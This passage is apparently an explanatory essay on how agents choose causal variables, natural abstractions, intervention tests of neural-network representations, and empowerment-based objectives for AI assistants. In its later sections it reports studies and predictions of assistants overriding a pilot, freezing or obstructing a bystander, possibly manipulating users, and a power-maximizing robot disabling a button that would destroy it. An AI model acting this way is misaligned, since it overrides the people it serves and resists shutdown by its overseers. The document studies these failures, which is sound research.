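A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. The slot a star was dropped into determined its brightness in one machine and its size in the other, and the remaining property was random. The participants dropped 18 stars into slots of their choice, then had to make something new.

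| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-large star | 45.5% | 63.3% | 12.5% |
| Extra-bright star | 42.4% | 70.0% | 12.5% |
| Large hat | 59.1% | 71.7% | 16.7% |
| Small hat | 53.0% | 65.0% | 16.7% |
| Bright bulb | 54.5% | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Dark bulb | 54.5% | 58.3% | 16.7% |

In the second study, people had to separate a feature they controlled from another feature of the same object that changed at random. An encoder has a similar task when it must keep a robot arm's position and ignore the television behind it, but it starts from pixels. The researchers had participants point to the biggest, smallest, brightest and darkest stars before showing them the machines, and every later question named the feature to produce. The study therefore shows that people can find the action that sets a variable they already have. To test whether control creates new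 variables, researchers could build a machine whose slots set an unfamiliar combination, such as size multiplied by brightness, and see whether people come to treat it as a single quantity.

### Infants and toddlers

Infants can't take instructions, so experiments with them come closer to showing what people do without a set goal. Yiu and colleagues review several. In work published in 1979, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to an infant's foot, and infants as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In other experiments, including one that J. S. Watson published in 1972, infants could start a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on what they did, but not when it happened regardless. They also kept turning their heads after they had stopped watching the display,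 apart from a brief glance to check that it had worked.

This suggests that infants enjoy the control more than the display. A 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues found that infants alternated between kicking and lying still, although constant kicking would have produced more movement. Alternating creates mutual information between action and result, which constant kicking cannot do because the action never varies. However, alternating is also the best way to find out whether kicking works, so the infants may have wanted knowledge as much as control.

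In one experiment, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car against a block, and a light came on. Pushing the car against a second block did nothing. When asked to make the light come on, the children pushed the car against the first block. Other children saw the car roll into the block by itself. They learned to look towards the light when the car moved, so they could predict that the light would come on, but they didn't push the car to turn it on. At about four, children do work out new actions from events that nobody caused.

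The two-year-olds in both groups saw the same regularity between the car and the light, but only those who had seen someone act used it to act themselves. This is good evidence that control shapes children's earliest ideas of cause, though the control can be someone else's. By age four, children no longer need to see someone act.

### The level at which people place a cause

A cause can also be described too broadly or too narrowly. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, proposed that people settle on the category with the highest contrast. Contrast is Ellery Eells's measure of causal strength, the amount by which a cause raises the probability of its effect. To put invented numbers on Lien and Cheng's example of smoking, suppose 10% of people smoke Virginia Slims, 20% smoke other brands, 20% inhale only harmless fumes such as steam, and 50% inhale nothing.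 Every smoker has a 15% risk of lung cancer, and everyone else has a 1% risk.

| Candidate cause | Risk with it | Risk without it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking Virginia Slims | 15% | 4.1% | 10.9 points |
| Smoking any cigarette | 15% | 1% | 14 points |
| Inhaling any fumes | 9.4% | 1% | 8.4 points |

The narrow category leaves other smokers in the comparison group, and the broad one adds people who inhale only steam. "Smoking any cigarette" avoids both problems.

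In Lien and Cheng's first experiment, 96 students imagined applying for a job as a gardener's assistant and had to work out what made a plant bloom. They saw dozens of substances that differed in colour and shape, and for each one they saw how many of the ten plants fed with it bloomed. For half the students, most plants bloomed when the substance had a cool colour. For the others, most bloomed when it had an irregular shape. Students could describe the substances at several levels, and Lien and Cheng arranged the data so that the contrast was highest at a level that wasn't obvious to the eye.

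| Level of description | Contrast, colour group | Contrast, shape group |
|---|---|---|
| One shade, or one variant of a shape | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| One colour, or one type of shape | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Warm or cool, regular or irregular | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any substance at all | 0.44 | 0.26 |

To find out which level the students had learned, Lien and Cheng asked them to sort sets of three substances by what causes blooming. One set included a substance in a warm colour the students hadn't seen before. They could pair it with a substance of a different warm colour or with a cool-coloured one of exactly the same shape. In the colour group, 56% paired the two warm colours, compared with 2% in the shape group. Another set included a substance with a new irregular shape. In the shape group, 69% paired it with a substance of a different irregular shape rather than one of exactly the same colour, compared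 with 6% in the colour group.

The level the students had learned also affected their predictions. Lien and Cheng told them that a friend abroad had fed a new substance, warm in colour and irregular in shape, to five plants, and that four had bloomed. Something about the friend's garden might have caused the blooming. Students who had learned that irregular shapes cause blooming were confident that the substance would also make plants bloom in the original garden, while those who had learned that cool colours cause it were mostly unsure. This comparison included only students who had sorted the substance as expected (79% of the shape group and 71% of the colour group).

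The gardener experiment is closer to how people form concepts than the star machines are, because nobody told the students that warmth or regularity mattered. A large minority of the colour group still sorted by shape when shown the new warm colour, so people don't find the best level automatically. The experiment also specified the outcome in advance, as causal feature learning does. Lien and Cheng assume that people already care about effects such as lung cancer or blooming.

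The results also fit more than one rule. Cool colours worked about equally well whatever their hue, so the causal partition would divide the colours into warm and cool, as maximal contrast does. The two rules can disagree when a cause has more than two strengths. Suppose equal numbers of patients take medicine A, medicine B or nothing, and 90%, 60% and 10% of them recover, respectively. Grouping the medicines together gives a contrast of 75 − 10 = 65 points, while separating A from the rest gives 90 − 35 = 55. Maximal contrast therefore groups the two medicines together, but the causal partition keeps all three options separate, as a patient would want.

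### Agents with different abilities

In these experiments, everyone could use the same machines or study the same plants. Agents outside the laboratory differ in their bodies and tools, so a method based on control gives them different variables. For a square that could move only diagonally, for example, such a method favoured the features *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* over *x* and *y*. *Causality in the human niche* accepts that an agent's causal model can depend on its goals, its perspective and its possible actions.

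Words can't depend on individual abilities in this way. Suppose a landlord controls the heating and a tenant doesn't. If only people who could set the temperature had a word for it, the tenant couldn't complain to the landlord about it. A better version of the idea is that words reflect what people can do collectively. Yiu and colleagues describe a development in this direction, in which children first learn how their own actions relate to results, then how other people's actions do, and finally learn relations that involve no one's actions. The two-year-olds who learned from watching a hand were at the middle stage.

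Sharing abilities makes a common vocabulary possible, but doesn't guarantee that there is only one good vocabulary. Höltgen (2021), in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, gives an algebraic example. Suppose two causes and two effects obey

*y*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose we replace the second cause with *x*<sub>2</sub>′ = *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and the second effect with *y*<sub>2</sub>′ = *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>. Multiplying the original equations gives *y*<sub>2</sub>′ = *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>′, so the new variables obey equations of the same form.

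For instance, let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be the settings of a heater and a humidifier, with *a*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 3. Settings of 1 and 4 raise the temperature by 2 units and the humidity by 12. In the new variables, the second cause is 8 and the second effect is 24, again three times as much. Temperature paired with "temperature times humidity" therefore fits the data as well as temperature paired with humidity.

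An agent with separate knobs for the heater and the humidifier has a reason to prefer the ordinary pair of variables, temperature and humidity. Turning up the heater changes only temperature, but it changes both variables in the new pair. If the heater's knob also turned down the humidifier enough to keep the product of temperature and humidity constant, the new pair would be the one the agent could change separately. An agent can therefore choose between the pairs by which variables it can control separately, but the choice can differ with the equipment.

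Höltgen prevents such recombinations by requiring each variable to make a separate contribution to the detailed description of the effect. With this rule, his method found two variables in climate data that correspond to the two known varieties of El Niño. He introduced the rule partly to select models that people can interpret, so some of the agreement with human concepts comes from the design. He also holds that no choice of variables is uniquely correct. He cites Woodward's criteria, which include a clear answer to what would happen if someone manipulated the variable, as well as sparse causal links, strong correlations and relations that survive a change of background conditions. Woodward conceded that there might be nothing systematic to say about choosing variables.

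### Things nobody can change

People have words for the moon, the last ice age and next year's eclipse, although nobody can change any of them. A vocabulary limited to things people can control would leave them all out. Yiu and colleagues answer that an intervention need only be conceivable. On their view, the moon causes the tides because the tides would change if we could move the moon.

Counting conceivable interventions is a reasonable account of what such a causal claim means, but it removes the reason for preferring temperature to the positions of molecules. Temperature was preferable because nobody can steer the molecules one by one. Steering them is conceivable, so their positions would qualify too.

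The answer also allows objects that no one would name. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with an AI alignment researcher, includes an example from philosophy, the object composed of one random piece each of Jupiter, Mars and someone's hat. Moving this object is as easy to conceive of as moving the moon. A push on one side of the moon moves all of it, while the other object would need a push in three places. This difference is a good reason to have a word for the moon and not for the composite, but it concerns how the parts hold together, which doesn't depend on what anyone can do.

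Many words don't pick out causes. Yiu and colleagues themselves distinguish causal relations from spatial, geometric and logical ones, so "between" and "triangle" would not count as causal. Even the concept of a tool includes more than its uses. According to *Causality in the human niche*, someone's concept of a bicycle covers how it works and what it is for, but also what it looks like, how it relates to other kinds of transport, and memories of learning to ride. An agent could therefore control a bicycle perfectly and still lack much of the human concept of one.

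### Information that travels far

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis explains why minds might share concepts, and the explanation does not start from what each mind controls. The hypothesis is that many different kinds of agent will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they consist mostly of information that is relevant far from the system it describes.

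The third part rests on a result that Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, after the game in which a message passes along a line of people. Suppose a region of the world can affect distant places only through a series of layers around it. By the data-processing inequality, each layer has no more information about the region than the layer before it. The amount can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Any information that noise hasn't destroyed after many layers must therefore be passed on almost perfectly. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but a handful of numbers for its position, orientation and the state of its lid are enough for most purposes at a distance.

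*Computing Natural Abstractions* reports a numerical test on a random network of 50,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few others plus noise. For two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables, at most seven summary variables, and probably about three, were needed to capture everything in one region that was relevant to the other. For a third region, the limit was eight, and again about three was more likely. The two most important summary variables for the first region were almost the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. As the region grew, its boundary included more variables, but the summary stayed the same size.

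This supports the idea that a small summary can serve many observers, but the result depends on most links being local. In networks where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summary needed 10 or 12 variables, and different observers didn't always need the same ones. The test also provides no direct evidence about people, since it used random networks, which contain no people or words.

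For an agent that acts at a distance, this criterion often selects the same variables as control does. Suppose someone turns a crank on the first of a long row of gears. The rotation reaches the last gear, but the vibrations of individual molecules in the first gear don't. Even a person who could set each of those molecules could affect the last gear only through the rotation. On AXRP, Wentworth says more generally that agents that want to change distant things will care about the abstractions because they can affect those things only through them.

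The season meets Wentworth's criterion because the length of the day, the temperature and the leaves all carry information about it across half the planet. But no one can change the season, so no agent has empowerment over it. By contrast, an agent that can put five different coins in a box in any of 120 orders, close the lid and later look inside has log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of empowerment over the order, but almost no information about the order leaves the box. People have a word for the season but none for any particular order of the coins, so Wentworth's criterion matches language better in these two cases.

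The disagreement arises because two things can share information without either influencing the other, as a barometer and a storm do. The numerical test measures how two regions vary together, so its summaries can include the effects of a common cause as well as any effect one region has on the other.

Wentworth also argues that babies must start with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a name, because they can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Examples alone couldn't rule out enough of the alternatives. Even the 10 by 10 black and white images used in causal feature learning can be sorted into "apple" and "not apple" in 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup> ways. This is a good argument that something restricts the possibilities, but it doesn't show what does. For example, babies might expect words to pick out things they can grasp and move, which would also help them learn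 "apple".

The hypothesis also does not make concepts fully independent of the observer. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with one antenna broadcasting an episode of *The Simpsons* in one direction and another broadcasting the residents' heart rates in a different direction. Wentworth agrees that the abstractions can then depend on the direction the information travels. An observer's position can therefore affect which abstractions it uses, much as an agent's abilities affect what it can control.

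### Intervention tests on neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often want to know whether a pattern of activity inside a network stands for a human concept. They can test this more strictly than psychologists because they can set every unit's activity exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a task about four shapes. The correct answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "false" if only one pair matches.

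One algorithm for the task checks whether the first pair matches (*Y*<sub>1</sub>), then whether the second pair matches (*Y*<sub>2</sub>), and answers "true" if *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> are equal. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of units represents *Y*<sub>1</sub>. The researcher runs the network on two pentagons, a triangle and a square, for which *Y*<sub>1</sub> is true, *Y*<sub>2</sub> is false and the answer is "false". Next, the researcher runs it on an input whose first two shapes differ and copies the activity of the suspected units into the first run. If those units represent *Y*<sub>1</sub>, neither pair now counts as matching, and the network's answer should change to "true".

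Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. It is a graded form of the test for an exact transformation. An accuracy of 100% seems to show that the network uses the concept "the first pair matches".

A concept may be spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible map to a layer's activity before they swap part of it, then map the result back. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that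 each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some activity in each layer can produce each possible answer. The network must also have enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

Copying one part of a layer's activity from another input usually gives a combination that no single input would produce. The proof uses an unrestricted map to send each such combination back to whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The map then works like a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

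Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can find such maps in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about one person giving something to another. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models whose parameters were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have contained a concept of who gives what to whom.

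The flexible maps didn't always succeed. On the pair-matching task, they reached over 80% in an untrained network but stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input before doing anything else. Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to the maps being too small.

Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest language model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end of training. But the preference for linear maps depends on an assumption about how networks store information that intervention tests can't justify. If a network stores a concept nonlinearly, a researcher limited to linear maps may miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

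Testing on new cases helps more. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low on names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had captured the concept of the giver should work for any name.

The same problem affects an agent that learns its own variables by acting. Suppose the only heater it can use hums more loudly the more it warms the room. One of the agent's learned variables might track the temperature or the hum, and either would pass every intervention test the agent could run with that heater. People who call the room warm mean its temperature, but no one could tell whether the agent's variable matches that concept until the agent used a silent heater.

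## Whether an agent should value what it can affect

The advice to focus on what one can control can mean several things when it is applied to an agent's values instead of its models. An agent could leave anything its actions can't change out of its planning. More radically, it could stop caring about those things. An agent that works for other people could also try to increase what those people can affect, without finding out what they want. Accepting one of these proposals doesn't commit anyone to the others, so each needs its own argument.

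### Ignoring what no action changes

Suppose someone cares about how a free Saturday goes and whether a distant coral reef survives, and their utility is the sum of the two. The reef's survival is worth 10 points, and its chance of surviving is 50% no matter what the person does.

| Option | Saturday | Reef, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Read | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Gardening is better by 2 points with or without the reef. In general, if utility is *U* = *V* + *W* and no action changes the probabilities of *W*, then for any two actions *a* and *b*,

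EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = E[*V* | do(*a*)] − E[*V* | do(*b*)].

The average of *W* cancels, however much the agent cares about it. Even if the reef were worth a million points, gardening would still be better by 2.

The argument requires utility to be a sum. In the umbrella example it isn't, because rain changes what carrying an umbrella is worth. Risk can create a less obvious exception. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their total money in thousands of dollars, and they can either take $16,000 or toss a coin for $36,000 or nothing. If they have no other money, taking the $16,000 gives a utility of 4 and the coin toss an average of 3. If they also have $100,000 in savings that neither option affects, the figures are 10.77 and 10.83, so the coin toss is better. The savings change which option is better because the square root of total money isn't a sum of separate terms for savings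 and winnings.

The argument must also cover every available action, including looking for new ones. Suppose the person would lose 1 point by spending part of Saturday reading about conservation, but would have a 30% chance of finding a way to make the reef's survival certain without losing any more points. Certain survival would add 5 points, so the search gains 1.5 points on average, which is more than the 1 point lost. The person therefore has some influence over the reef, even though they seemed to have none.

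### Removing it from one's values

Now suppose the person can also work an extra shift and donate the pay. Doing so is worth 4 points as a way to spend Saturday and raises the reef's chance of survival to 80%.

| Option | Saturday | Reef, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Work and donate | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Someone who had only left the reef out of earlier plans can put it back and donate. If they had stopped caring about it, they would compare 6 points for gardening with 4 for donating, and choose gardening. This loses a point by their original values, but they have no reason to correct it because their new values don't count it as a mistake. They would also never have made the search.

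In a milder version of the proposal, the agent's values change with its abilities, so it starts to care about the reef when it becomes able to help. This can give the agent a reason to lose abilities. Suppose a patient's pain counts as −10 and a nurse can reduce it to −5. If the nurse throws away the key to the medicine cabinet, the nurse can no longer affect the pain, so it stops counting and the total is 0 instead of −5. A nurse who judged the future by present values would keep the key, but would also not want to stop caring about the patient if the key were lost.

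Weighting each concern by how reliably the agent can affect it is no better. Under this rule, a parent should care more about the temperature of a child's bedroom than about the child's health, because the temperature is easier to control.

### Sour grapes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink, without the person intending it, to fit what they can get. The book distinguishes adaptation from learning, as when someone tastes the grapes and finds them sour, and from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want different things. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to change the options. If the fox finds a ladder and wants the grapes again, it had only adapted to being unable to reach them.

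Elster was interested in how to judge societies. If people are content only because they have stopped wanting what they can't have, their contentment is poor evidence that their society treats them well. Similarly, an agent that stops valuing what it can't affect may become more satisfied while nothing it originally cared about has improved.

The best case for dropping a concern is that wanting something can itself do harm. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to desire only what is up to them, because other desires lead to disappointment. Suppose worrying about the reef does 0.2 points of harm a week, or 10 points over fifty weeks, and there is a 5% chance that a way to help worth 20 points will appear. Giving up the concern then avoids 10 points of harm and loses 1 point of benefit on average. This is character planning, and the person's original values support it if they include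 peace of mind. But the argument depends on the figures, so it justifies giving up particular wishes, not a general rule of valuing only what one can affect. An agent that can leave the reef out of its plans without worrying about it has no such reason to change.

Someone designing a machine could have another reason to make it care only about what its present tools affect, which is that such a machine has less motive to acquire new tools. That limit may be useful, but the reason for it comes from the designer's values, which extend well beyond what the machine's tools can affect.

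### Giving other people more influence

An agent that works for someone else could try to increase that person's empowerment. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an artificial agent that did this wouldn't need to learn a detailed model of human values, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Evolution favours having children, but a newborn's brain can't plan for something about thirty years away. On Cannell's account, evolution therefore gave people drives that serve empowerment, including curiosity, the desire for status and much of what they find fun. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the love and empathy that bind people to family and allies. Increasing people's influence would then advance most of what they value in the long run.

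In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves. Cannell mostly agreed that people have such desires directly, and that empowerment explains how they evolved. But what explains a desire can differ from what is desired. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, but parents care about the children themselves, not about spreading their genes.

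Byrnes added that an agent devoted to someone's empowerment would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Spending $100 on a good dinner leaves a person with fewer options the next day. Cannell replied that designers could give more weight to the near future and rely on learned human values for short-term wishes. This would help, but the agent would then have to learn what people want after all.

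A further objection is that the assistant could empower someone by changing what they want. On Monday it could either earn money for them or manipulate them into wanting more power, and either could leave them more empowered from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that an agent more capable than people would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. If so, it would rarely need to manipulate anyone, but it would still have no reason to avoid manipulation when that was more effective.

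Small experiments have produced related problems. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested an automatic copilot for a simulated lunar lander. When they gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, presumably because a craft in the air has more places to go than one that has landed. Cannell describes another study, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant opened doors for a leader without knowing the leader's goal. When the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it kept the leader out of a tunnel that had few options inside but a large reward at the far end.

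Vivek Myers and colleagues made the approach practical in larger environments with *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They trained a neural network to distinguish states that had followed a person's action from states drawn at random, and used it to estimate how much the person's actions influenced the future. Their assistant did better than earlier empowerment methods on simple test problems and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. As in the earlier studies, the assistant served only one person.

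### When helping one person reduces another's influence

Homes and hospitals usually contain several people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed that an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment can reduce another's. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, reports tests on 400 random layouts of a 5 by 5 grid containing walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal square and, on arriving, got a new goal elsewhere.

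The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They estimated empowerment as the mutual information between a person's first move and their position three steps later, with all moves equally likely. A bystander counted as disempowered if it had less influence than it would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

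| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other assistant had less reason to do so because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. But this second assistant did harm in other ways. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

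The paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's influence, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. The 96% is therefore strong evidence of harm. The figures from 27% to 61% show that harm is common, but not that assistance usually causes it. The comparison with a random assistant also affects the results. In one layout the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant never freed it because the user had no use for that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but with no assistant the bystander would have been just as stuck.

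One remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 other layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change raised the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. They weighted the two people equally, and note that the method does not determine whose influence should come first.

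### Counting the goals a person can reach

Influence is also of little use to a person unless it is over something they want. The economist Amartya Sen judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, partly because people with few opportunities often learn to want little. In a similar spirit, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that counts the goals a person could reach. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives much of the measure's form from axioms, such as that adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the measured power.

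For each possible goal *g*, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ<sub>g</sub> *C*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power, while someone who can reach any of four goals, but only half the time, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

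The probabilities describe what the person would achieve in practice, including mistakes. An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one that used this measure would stop at about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. The person would pick the option they wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 95% on a menu of two. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits compared with 0.9 for the menu of two, so the measure limits the number of options less than one might expect.

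To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*I*<sub>h</sub></sup>,

where *I*<sub>h</sub> is the power of person *h* and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, and *P* is 0. If an assistant takes away the first person's only choice, that person's term rises to 1. The sum then exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains, so *P* always falls. The 2025 paper describes this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

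This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking away one person's choice and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that if everyone starts with 1 bit and *k* is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1, no gain to *k* other people can outweigh one person's loss of choice. Protecting one person's last choice against the interests of a thousand others therefore requires ξ to be about 10.

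The experimental evidence is limited. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Only one person was present, so the experiment didn't test how the measure balances competing interests. The theoretical analysis also makes a worrying prediction that a robot that maximizes people's power would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help.

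*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a high enough level of this kind of power, the ability to reach goals, guarantees some empowerment. Suppose a person can reliably reach whichever of four separate goals they choose. Someone watching could then tell which goal they were pursuing, which is 2 bits of information. Since the person's choice affects events only through their actions, their empowerment over the whole course of events must be at least 2 bits.

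The converse fails, because more empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach more goals. Suppose a robot can give a person a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any of the four goals. In each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the robot instead disables the board and makes the goals reachable, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, which leaves every goal out of reach.

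Watching for signs of a person's goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a machine with two functions does what its user wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the user's goal from the result. If someone secretly swaps the two functions and the user keeps pressing the same buttons, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the user never gets what they want.

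These examples were designed to be extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome counted as a goal and nothing was swapped. Even there, the state with the highest empowerment was also the one that revealed the most about the person's goal only 58% of the time.

### Choosing the list of outcomes

All these measures depend on a description of outcomes, which a person has to supply in most cases. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the only outcome that counts towards people's empowerment is the square they are standing on. An assistant could make every tool in a workshop unusable without reducing anyone's empowerment score, as long as people could still walk around.

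Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires a list of possible goals. Suppose an assistant can take a patient either to a library with 1,000 books or to a clinic where the patient can accept or refuse a treatment. If reading each book is a separate goal, the library gives the patient about 10 bits of power and the clinic gives 1. If "read a book" is a single goal, the library gives 0 bits. They acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a different list would give different numbers, and that a robot maximizing this kind of power could exploit the choice of list.

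One option in the appendix is to make every state in the robot's model a possible goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. The user's measured power then depends on how detailed the model is. Suppose a machine reliably serves tea or coffee, which gives its user 1 bit of power. If the model also records which of two identical cups the machine happens to use, there are four states, and the user can bring about any particular one only half the time. With ζ = 2, their power falls to log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, although they can still have whichever drink they want. The 2025 paper had warned against using single states as goals because the measure would not behave well when someone refined the model.

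Empowerment stays at 1 bit in this case, because the cup carries no information about the user's choice. But if the user could also choose between the identical cups, both measures would rise to 2 bits, even though the choice of cup is worthless.

Cannell prefers to define empowerment over the states in the assistant's own learned model of the world. If only sensor readings counted, a person standing in front of a mirror would appear to have a lot of influence. With a learned model, nobody has to list by hand which differences count, but they then depend on the training, and a model trained to identify actions may leave out things that people care about. Grouping outcomes by how much their differences are worth would put the cups together and keep the treatment separate. But that requires people's utilities, and empowerment was attractive mainly because an assistant could do without them.
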